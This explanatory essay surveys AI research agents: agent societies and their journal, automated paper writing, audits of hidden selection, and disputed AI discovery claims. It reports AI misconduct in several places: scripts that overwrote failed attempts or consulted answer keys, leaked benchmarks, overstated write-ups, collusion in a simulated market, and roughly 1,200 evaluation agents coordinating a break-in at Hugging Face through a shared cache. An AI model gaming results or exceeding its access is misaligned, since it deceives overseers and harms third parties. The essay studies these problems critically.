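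AutoSci has such a check, called Trust Guard. Software first tests whether a new entry has the right form and links. A separate reviewer agent then judges whether evidence supports the entry and whether the entry agrees with the existing memory. The system quarantines entries that fail. But if the memory already contains a mistake, the reviewer may judge a correct result to be wrong because it contradicts that mistake.

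Symposium avoids this problem because it records who claimed what and keeps no official version of the truth. Bad work can enter freely, and Pratt leaves the members to judge it, perhaps with the help of an agent that publishes a regular journal of reviews. An agent that reads an old claim but misses the later correction will still be misled. Choosing between an agreed picture and an open history matters more as communities grow, as in the society of 936 agents that keeps its own ledger.

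Even accurate records of failure can do harm. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, notes on earlier failures sped up work on open-ended tasks, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying approaches not already on record. An idea may also have failed because of a bug or a bad setting. Station's designers had evidently seen this happen, since they included a reflection prompt about whether the agent has dismissed a whole class of methods because of a single run.

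The most striking case of a shared mistake comes from a version of Station in which Chung and Du switched off the reviewer and told five agents that they had no task and could do as they liked. The agents noticed that the same action used different numbers of tokens at different times. This happened because the system added other agents' public messages to each agent's input, and the length of those messages varied. But the agents decided that the Station had a "metabolism", and later that it was alive. They then made a rule that only one of them could be "active" in each tick. Token use fell sharply because there were fewer messages, but the agents took this as proof of their theory. They believed it until the run ended at tick 700.

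Here agents did settle on a common rule that no person had written, and it was useful even though the theory behind it was false. Chung and Du blame the models' tendency to agree with one another and the lack of outside signals that could have corrected them. The second explanation seems incomplete, because token use was a real measurement and the rule did reduce it. But the false theory and the correct one both predicted that reduction. The agents could have told them apart by keeping the number of active agents the same and changing only the length of their messages. The agents in the diamond experiment rejected their first design for this kind of flaw, but they had instructions to review each other's work and a principal investigator who could reject it.

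## A society of 936 AI scientists and the journal it founded

In the second half of 2026, research agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks publishing on a shared preprint server. The study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, is probably the most direct test so far of whether agents develop common rules for correcting mistakes, giving credit and accepting claims. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the study for alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing scientific papers, and Markus Buehler of MIT was among the senior authors. Schmidgall had earlier helped build AgentRxiv. The agent community produced its own journal, whereas in Station, Du and Chung supplied the reviewer and its guidelines.

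### Thirty-five laboratories on one server

The experiment ran from mid-August to November, Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The agents read the literature, formed hypotheses, wrote code, ran experiments and posted the results. Their subjects included machine learning, the physics of the Sun and checking medical studies.

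Maier (2026) gives the fullest account of the study in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The community grew in three stages, from one laboratory to five and then to 35. By the end, 936 agents had posted 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they opened themselves. About two thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

People set up the hardware, fixed the budgets and chose the research topics. They were supposed to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents, though this depended on 35 separate groups following the rule. The agents had less choice of subject than Station's agents, but more say in how they dealt with one another.

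The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Adam's logical tree had done something similar for one investigation. Most of the experiments involved training or probing language models with up to 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by running code.

### Where the habits came from

Agents that behave alike don't necessarily share a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that norms depend on shared expectations, and that researchers have often treated matching behaviour as sufficient evidence of them. Two agents built on the same model may both correct their mistakes because they had the same training. Better evidence would be that agents expect corrections from one another and object when none comes. Language models seem capable of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),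 a survey, describes an experiment in which agents developed "metanorms" through conversation alone. These are rules about enforcing rules, such as punishing those who let offenders off.

Maier writes that several good habits appeared in the society without anyone imposing them. That description fits some of the habits better than others:

| Habit | What happened | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
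| Correcting one's own claims | In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents did this publicly before publication, 32 times in total | Apparently the agents |
| Valuing negative results | Agents cited them as often as positive ones | An incentive, since this followed a change that gave both kinds equal credit; Maier doesn't say who made the change |
| Auditing findings | Agents recomputed headline results from saved files and reproduced every claim they tested | Agents did the audits, but relied on a ledger that people may have required |
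| Reviewing papers for a journal | One laboratory founded a journal in the final week | An agent edited it; it is unclear whether people suggested it |

Self-correction is the best candidate for a norm that the agents started. Agents often corrected a result within hours of announcing it, before it had reached a finished paper. Still, two thirds of the agents in that laboratory made no public correction, and we don't know how many of them had anything to correct. The habit also has an obvious human precedent in the many corrections and retractions in the models' training data.

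The treatment of negative results looks more like a response to rewards. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, whereas in many human fields most published papers report success. If equal credit for negative results caused the difference, that would suggest agents, like people, publish what their community rewards. But weak hypotheses or experiments too small to detect an effect would also produce many negative results, so the low figure alone is not a sign of good science.

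### The Journal of Agent Research

The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. At first it worked much like a human journal, with a panel of language-model referees reading each manuscript and writing criticisms without looking at the code.

Then the credits that paid for the referees ran out, and the panel stopped. In the meantime the agent editor read the code of three papers waiting for review. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious gap between code and claim in each of them:

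- In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Each of these faults would make a result look better than it was, and a manuscript could easily contain no sign of them. The third would probably also have passed an audit against the ledger, because if a script writes false successes into the output file, the numbers in the paper will match the file.

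The editor warned the other agents. A hundred seconds later, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

This is the clearest sign in the study of a norm affecting behavior, because one agent stated a standard and another applied it to itself, at some disadvantage to itself. It is only one case, though, and it began by accident. The agents had copied the human custom of judging a paper by its text, even though they can read code easily, and the editor tried a better method only when the money for the usual procedure ran out.

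### Reading the paper or running the code

The journal also tested its referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones because those versions disclosed the limitation. The editor said that referees who see only the text "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

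An objection from these referees was therefore almost no evidence that a draft was broken. Suppose an editor knows that half the drafts are broken. The referees object to 21 drafts, of which 11 are broken, so an objection raises the probability that a draft is broken only from 50% to 52%. If a journal rejected papers on this basis, authors who admitted a weakness would do no better than authors who hid it, and would soon learn to stop admitting weaknesses.

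The same kind of criticism became much more useful once somebody tested it. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees evidently had some sense of what mattered, since a major criticism was about two and a half times as likely to be fatal. But an editor who trusted them would have been wrong about half the major criticisms and would have overlooked 24 fatal minor ones. (These are counts of criticisms, and several may concern the same paper.)

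Human referees have the same difficulty. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a tool for checking drafts, notes that mismatches between a paper and its code are almost invisible to human reviewers because they rarely open the code. The tool compares the two. If the paper names one training algorithm and the settings file names another, the tool issues only a warning, because the file may be out of date. If a component described in the paper is missing from the code, it reports an error.

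For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had examined the papers' code. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it, and that if the AI reviewer was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Some admitted they hadn't gone through the code themselves, so they were relying on the AI reviewer's description of it.

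*FactReview* (2026) also runs the code to check whether the results support the claims. In a study of 36 papers, human reviewers who used it found an average of 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 when they worked alone, and took 74% less time. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study of 135 AI-written papers in which checks on the final manuscript also did poorly.

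There is also good evidence in favour of AI referees. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid human experts and that editors and authors considered unusually good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), they report that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the journal's experience, because a language model can write a better report than a human expert and still miss a fault that is visible only in the code, as the expert probably would too.

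### Many referees with the same blind spots

Adding referees helps only if they make different mistakes. Many of the society's agents ran on the same few families of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. The study also tested 21 text-only judges, each a different configuration of a hosted model, and all 21 failed a simple check. They had to tell a real paper from the same words in a jumbled order, which should be easy for a judge that follows an argument.

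Using models from different companies doesn't completely solve the problem. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together without becoming more like the human ratings. Such referees can therefore agree more without becoming more accurate, at least if the human ratings are a fair guide. They may not be, and the study gave the models no credit for real weaknesses that the human reviewers missed.

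Tests with planted errors avoid that problem, because the experimenter knows what is wrong with each paper. They also make mixed panels look considerably better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all the models together caught 83.3%.

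The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions of information from the paper. Omissions are hard for a referee to spot from the text alone, and the faults in the agent journal's three papers were partly of this kind. For example, a referee reading only the manuscript could not have known that a script overwrote failed attempts unless the manuscript mentioned it. Mixing models is a sensible way to catch mistakes in the text, but a referee needs the code to catch the rest.

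### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

The agents were much better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a new training technique raises a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 50%, which is guessing, to 60%. A test with 50 questions would reach the usual threshold for significance only about one time in four. The other three times, an agent that followed the reasoning in those abstracts would report that the technique doesn't work. Similarly, the withdrawn paper's accuracy of 64.6% wasn't significant, but that doesn't show that the method is useless.

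In another case, agents ran into rate limits, which block a program that sends a service too many requests. They plotted thousands of the resulting error messages and described the graph as showing a "collapse" of self-improvement. Recomputing the graph from the saved files would have confirmed every point on it. The audits in the society reproduced every claim they tested, which suggests the agents' arithmetic and record-keeping were sound, but reproducing a result this way can't reveal that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

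The journal's referees flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of the submissions. Some of those complaints were probably unfair, given how often the referees objected to corrected drafts, but the 68% figure suggests that many were justified.

### Were the agents more rigorous than people?

The study compared 202 agent papers with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale without being told who had written them.

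| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (how well claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) accordingly reported that the agents had done more rigorous research than humans. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower than the human papers, though not significantly. So the ratings are better evidence for the first laboratory's methods than for the rigour of AI agents in general.

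The judges are a further reason for caution, because they saw only the text, and judges of that type had failed the scrambled-text check. The agents' high scores on claim calibration are also odd, given that so many of them misread null results. Human preprints may overclaim even more, or the judges may have rewarded careful-sounding language.

The gap in novelty looks small in these ratings but much larger in a second comparison. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones. The study compared 125 of their papers on this subject with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and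 11% of the agents'. Most of the agents' papers only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because conferences select papers partly for novelty, while the agents could post whatever they had. The preprints in the first comparison had not gone through that selection, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Even so, where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

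The agents didn't build on one another's work much either. Their chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, were no longer than chance would predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. The society had a shared store, common record-keeping and some shared standards for correcting errors, but not yet the main benefit of a standardised method.

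### Norms that arise and norms that people design

Language models reach agreement easily. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents choosing between two meaningless options converged, although they were not told to agree or rewarded for it. Any choice works for a convention like this if everyone makes it, as with which side of the road to drive on, but a whole community can agree on a bad rule for accepting scientific claims.

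Agents can also organise themselves for purposes nobody wanted. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days they had introduced mailboxes, recruiters, cryptographic signatures and conventions for vetoing plans. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, conclude that a large population of agents will develop some form of organisation anyway, so people should design it. They also doubt that instructions are enough. In a simulated market they cite, enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference.

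Their own design, Research City, has about ten thousand agents, including a few hundred principal investigators who compete for computing time and direct the others. A human mayor announces a topic and a budget, and each investigator can submit a proposal or decline with written reasons. Three judges then score every proposal separately. The first assesses whether the method would support the claim, the second whether the work justifies the resources it would use, and the third whether the possible result justifies the risk.

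Two of the rules address problems that appeared in the alphaXiv society. Laboratories receive funding before anyone knows the result, so a negative finding costs them no money. Some investigators are professional skeptics, who apply for funds to replicate or refute other agents' work and never exchange messages with the agents they check. This protects them from pressure to agree, but not from blind spots that come from using the same model.

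The mayor first asked for improvements to the pretraining of language models, the long initial stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. The laboratories turned to "growth", which means building a large model out of a smaller trained one. An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A laboratory with no stake in that result then rebuilt the experiment, counted all the computing, and found that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less. Other laboratories tested the claim and didn't all agree, so the mayor has opened a new call to settle the matter.

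Here later work did take up a question that earlier work had left open, and nobody assigned the check, although the mayor helped by basing each new call on the laboratories' papers. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their city with an unorganised crowd of agents with the same computing budget, so it is too early to credit the rules with the result. The rules also didn't stop one agent from citing another laboratory's numbers as its own. It had found the experiment in the list of jobs on the shared computers and mistaken it for its own earlier work.

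People have also designed journals for agents. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026), describes MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026. The journal has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces its five rules. Agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews, and each review panel uses different model families where possible. Anyone can download the full record of submissions, reviews and decisions.

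These rules address shared blind spots and careless reviewing from the start, which the Journal of Agent Research did not. But that journal's editor could change how it judged papers within minutes, and the change exposed three bad papers and led to the withdrawal of a fourth. Fixed rules might have prevented the editor from doing so. Research City leaves more room for such changes in principle. Its calls, invitations and instructions to judges are all text, and Asaria and colleagues point out that the agents could rewrite them if someone asked them to improve their own institutions. Nobody has asked them yet. If someone did, people would still control the total supply of computing, but the agents would set the standards by which they fund and judge research.

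## Machine-written research papers and what reviewers can check

The referees at the agents' journal missed serious faults until the editor opened the code. Reviewers of machine-written papers are usually in the same position, because they receive a manuscript and must judge experiments that nobody watched. The best-known source of such manuscripts is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. Chris Lu and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *The AI Scientist*, and published a revised account in *Nature* in 2026.

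### From an idea to an automated review

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, so it can run all its experiments on a computer. In the 2024 version, people supplied a template, a small working program that trained one kind of model and plotted the results. A language model then took the work through four stages:

- It proposed changes to the program, rated its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched a database of papers to discard ideas that already existed.
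- A coding assistant made the changes, ran the program and used the results to plan the next run.
- The model wrote a paper in the usual conference format from its notes and plots, and looked up references.
- An automated reviewer scored the paper by the guidelines of the NeurIPS conference and recommended acceptance or rejection.

Each machine-written paper cost about $15. Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 500 past submissions to the ICLR conference and reported a balanced accuracy of 65%, against 66% for human reviewers in a similar comparison. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%. The automated reviewer predicted decisions about as well as people did, but neither was very accurate.

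The 2026 paper adds a mode in which the system writes its own code without a template. It explores experiments as a tree. It tries several versions at once, drops those that crash and builds on the most promising. A model that can read images criticises the figures. Lu and colleagues also report that newer language models produce better papers, but the scores come from their own automated reviewer. The most important addition is a test with human reviewers.

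### One manuscript out of three

With the organisers' agreement, the developers submitted three machine-written manuscripts to a 2025 ICLR workshop on ideas that had not worked as hoped. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough to pass the first round. The manuscript reported that a training penalty meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways had made little difference. The developers withdrew it before a final decision, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

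The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Among three average submissions, the chance of at least one passing would have been about 97% (1 − 0.3³), and the most likely number to pass would have been two. The actual result, one pass in three, is slightly below that, though three manuscripts are far too few to measure a success rate. People had also picked the three from a larger batch. The developers judged that none of them met the standard of the main conference, which rejects most submissions.

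The test is good evidence that a machine-written paper can look like an ordinary workshop paper to experts. It provides very little evidence about whether the experiments were sound, because the reviewers judged the text. The developers found mistakes in the accepted manuscript that the reviewers had let pass, such as crediting a type of network invented in 1997 to a textbook from 2016.

Some errors concern the methods. In the 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues examined one of the system's papers closely and found that it named a graphics chip that the experiments had not used. The system had no information about which chip it was running on, so the name was apparently a guess. The same paper described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. A careful reader could notice this second mistake from the text, but would need access to the computer to notice the first.

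Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the 2024 version of the AI Scientist themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the papers contained invented numbers. Its novelty check classed well-known ideas as new. One experiment was meant to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy from a method that used more computing. Models have become much better at coding since then, so crashes are probably less of a problem now. But a system can still hide how it arrived at a result, even when its code always runs.

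### What the logs contain

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden faults of this kind in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They tested for four:

- choosing benchmarks that flatter the method
- letting information from the test data leak into training
- choosing a measure of success because it gives a better score
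- running many experiments and selecting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

They used an artificial task that could not have been in the models' training data, and designed a separate experiment to expose each fault. Several appeared, some more serious than others. All are easy to overlook because a paper normally describes only the benchmarks, measures and runs that its author kept.

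Suppose a new training method has no effect, and chance makes one comparison in 20 look statistically significant. A system that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. If its paper describes only that comparison, every sentence in it may be true, and a reviewer could rerun the published code and get the same number. The system's log would list the other 19 comparisons. Luo and colleagues found that an audit with access to the logs and code detected the faults far better than one with the paper alone, and they want journals and conferences to require logs and code.

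Few developers release that much. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed what outsiders can inspect. They screened 125 candidate works, included 35, and read 26 in full, of which 24 described systems that can run. For each, they recorded which stages of research the system covers, how autonomous it is, where people step in and how its developers evaluated it. They also recorded what the developers released, how the developers checked that a result was new, and whether the developers disclosed how they selected the results they reported.

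Of the 24 systems, 20 (83%) came with code, but only nine (38%) came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a record of what the system did. Developers reported a method for checking novelty for only 38% of the systems. Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what these systems produce and what anyone can check.

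Nine of the systems ran a closed loop. In seven, the loop only reran experiments mechanically, and in an eighth, the only evidence that it worked was the developers' word. Only the ninth, a materials research system that predates language-model agents, had outside validation. These figures are a rough guide because the sample is small and the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty and autonomy than about what the developers had released. Low disclosure doesn't mean the results are wrong, but the robot scientist Adam had a fuller record in 2009 than most of these systems have now.

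### Twelve models with similar ideas

Complete records would let a reviewer check how a system tested its hypothesis, but not whether the hypothesis was worth testing. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that current agents are weak at judging this. They accept that agents are useful as "co-scientists", but think larger models and better tools will not be enough to fix the weakness. Their argument covers the natural sciences and exempts mathematics, where a computer can report an error within seconds.

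They give four reasons. People still choose the problems, and AI tools draw them towards ones that are easy to measure. Models can't learn from most failed experiments or much of practical laboratory skill, because the scientific literature omits them. Training on human preferences pushes models towards answers that most people find familiar. Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, whereas scientists have to revise their approach over weeks as results come in.

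There is some evidence for each. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%. They also cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. In a 2016 study they cite, a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. That study also shows that the second problem can be fixed if laboratories are willing to share their failed experiments.

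Their own experiment tested whether different models produce different ideas. They gave 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI about a hundred papers, half on materials and half on biology. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. That task has a correct answer, so the models should agree. In the other task, where variety would be welcome, a model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend the work. Each model did each task ten times per paper.

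To compare the answers, the group turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 means that two answers point in the same direction. For new hypotheses, the results were as follows:

| | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of answers from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
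| Effective number of distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The effective number in the last two rows would be 1 if all ten answers were the same and 10 if they had nothing in common. A laboratory that consults ten models instead of one therefore gains only about half an idea on the biology papers and 0.7 of an idea on the materials papers.

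This supports the claim that the models converge, but the reason is less clear. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is "consistent with" the effect of training on human preferences. The models were also trained on much of the same literature, and all of them were extending the same paper, which limits the sensible answers. Ten human specialists given one paper might overlap a good deal too. Whatever the cause, a second model is a poor source of fresh hypotheses for a community of agents, much as it is a poor source of independent criticism.

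One proposed remedy, which would also help with hidden selection, is to require an AI scientist to register its hypothesis in a public, machine-readable store before running any test. Human scientists often resist this as extra paperwork, but an agent could do it with one automatic request. The store would keep the failures that papers leave out, and developers could use it to see whether agents keep proposing the same hypotheses. The scheme would depend on developers agreeing to use it.

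### Two tests with a human answer to compare

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested the quality of ideas more directly, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

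The models overstated these results in their write-ups. A reviewer with only the write-up would have had no human method for comparison, and might well have accepted a small gain as a worthwhile advance. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues had tried something similar in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach. However, these researchers are also the reviewers best able to notice when an agent has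 missed the point, because they know what the work involved.

These tests fit the results of TasteVal, where models chose experiments efficiently but invented nothing. They are also unusually strict reviews, because Epoch AI knew how large a gain was possible, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already worked on the question. A journal that receives a new result from an agent normally has neither advantage.

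### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that could not be checked against a known answer. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a new biology laboratory meant to speed up discoveries that begin when somebody notices something odd in nature. Claude agents search DNA databases and propose hypotheses, and human scientists do the laboratory work.

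*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists asked AI agents to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search lasted 21.5 hours and took 949 agent sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

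An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern and searched for earlier papers on it. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but it lacks the accompanying *cas* genes.

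The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the finding than for others:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | Anyone can look for them in the DNA sequences |
| The phage reads the repeats out as a set of short RNAs | Laboratory tests by Anthropic's own scientists, and published data from one phage in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of its RNA |
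| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on the short RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system does something useful for the phage | Its function is unknown |

Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing at MIT and the Broad Institute, read the preprint. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that collects the press reports, Zhang called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. He was giving his opinion of a manuscript, and Anthropic's own scientists did all the new laboratory tests.

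### Who discovered it?

Within days, a biologist objected that the finding wasn't new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the team's work. According to Bot Mutiny, Mario Rodríguez Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team told it.

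Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not access them. Nobody has produced evidence against these claims. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. If so, the agents could have found the pattern on their own without being the first to find it.

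To check for novelty, the agent searched the literature, which is more than most developers in the survey could report, but no search can find results kept in another laboratory's files. The log can show that the agent noticed the repeats in the raw DNA and then counted them, but not what in the model's training made it look there. To settle Mestre's question, an outsider would have to examine Anthropic's training data.

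The announcement also simplifies how much Claude did by itself. Anthropic wrote that its scientists' part "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But according to Bot Mutiny's description of the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, and then people directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely," by Claude. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considered even that degree of independence a major advance.

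Other critics think the agents stopped short of a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that quoted a biologist's widely shared post. The post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR partly supports this argument. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, and biologists took another 20 years to show by experiment that it protects bacteria from viruses. But they could not have begun without the odd pattern, so noticing one has some value. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of the same article, also grants that narrowing down the candidates is useful. It criticises AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers instead of tools, when new knowledge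 usually comes from many people working together with a growing set of instruments.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could discover anything. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a view they call Cognitivist, on which a discoverer needs certain mental capacities, such as understanding or an awareness of its own reasoning. On this view, AI systems can't discover anything because they lack these capacities. Duede and Friedman disagree. They think discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, whatever capacities the discoverer has.

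Their approach seems more useful for a case like ART because it focuses on what people have learned. Most biologists have learned that the repeats exist and that the phage turns them into RNA, though Mestre's team says it already knew about the repeats. The largest open question is what the system is for, and whoever answers it will have a stronger claim than either Mestre's team or the agents.

### Cheap conjectures and slow tests

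In July 2026, two months before the ART announcement, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) described the general problem. In Karl Popper's terms, agents have made conjectures easy to produce in large numbers, but refuting them still takes laboratories, money and time. Even a fully automated laboratory can't make cells grow faster.

Google DeepMind gives two examples from Co-Scientist, its agent for generating hypotheses. In one, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. He described the problem to Co-Scientist before publishing the answer. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was his own. Penadés could immediately recognise it as correct only because his team had already done the experiments, whereas anyone without those results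 would have had five explanations to test.

In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to compare a scientist with a machine, but the example shows that evidence for the agent's suggestions came only when somebody tested them on cells.

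Google DeepMind recommends four things to governments and research funders:

- Give scientists wide access to agents, including independent scientists who can evaluate them.
- Prepare public data so that agents can use it, with safeguards for sensitive material such as health records.
- Expand laboratories, both by opening existing public facilities to people who want to test computational predictions and by building automated ones.
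- Let peer reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors, and have researchers document their own use of AI.

Google sells AI systems, so it stands to gain from the first of these. Wider access alone would also produce more hypotheses that need testing. The third addresses the bottleneck most directly. Some money is already available, including $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of automated laboratories. But the A-Lab dispute showed that more laboratories would also need more people, or much better software, to interpret the measurements.

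Google DeepMind suggests documenting AI use with short "Human-AI Interaction Cards" that record the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. These would help show who contributed what, which was unclear in the case of ART. They would not reveal the kind of selection that Luo and colleagues looked for, because the researcher would still choose what counts as a main insight. To detect such selection, a reviewer would need the complete log and probably an agent to read it.

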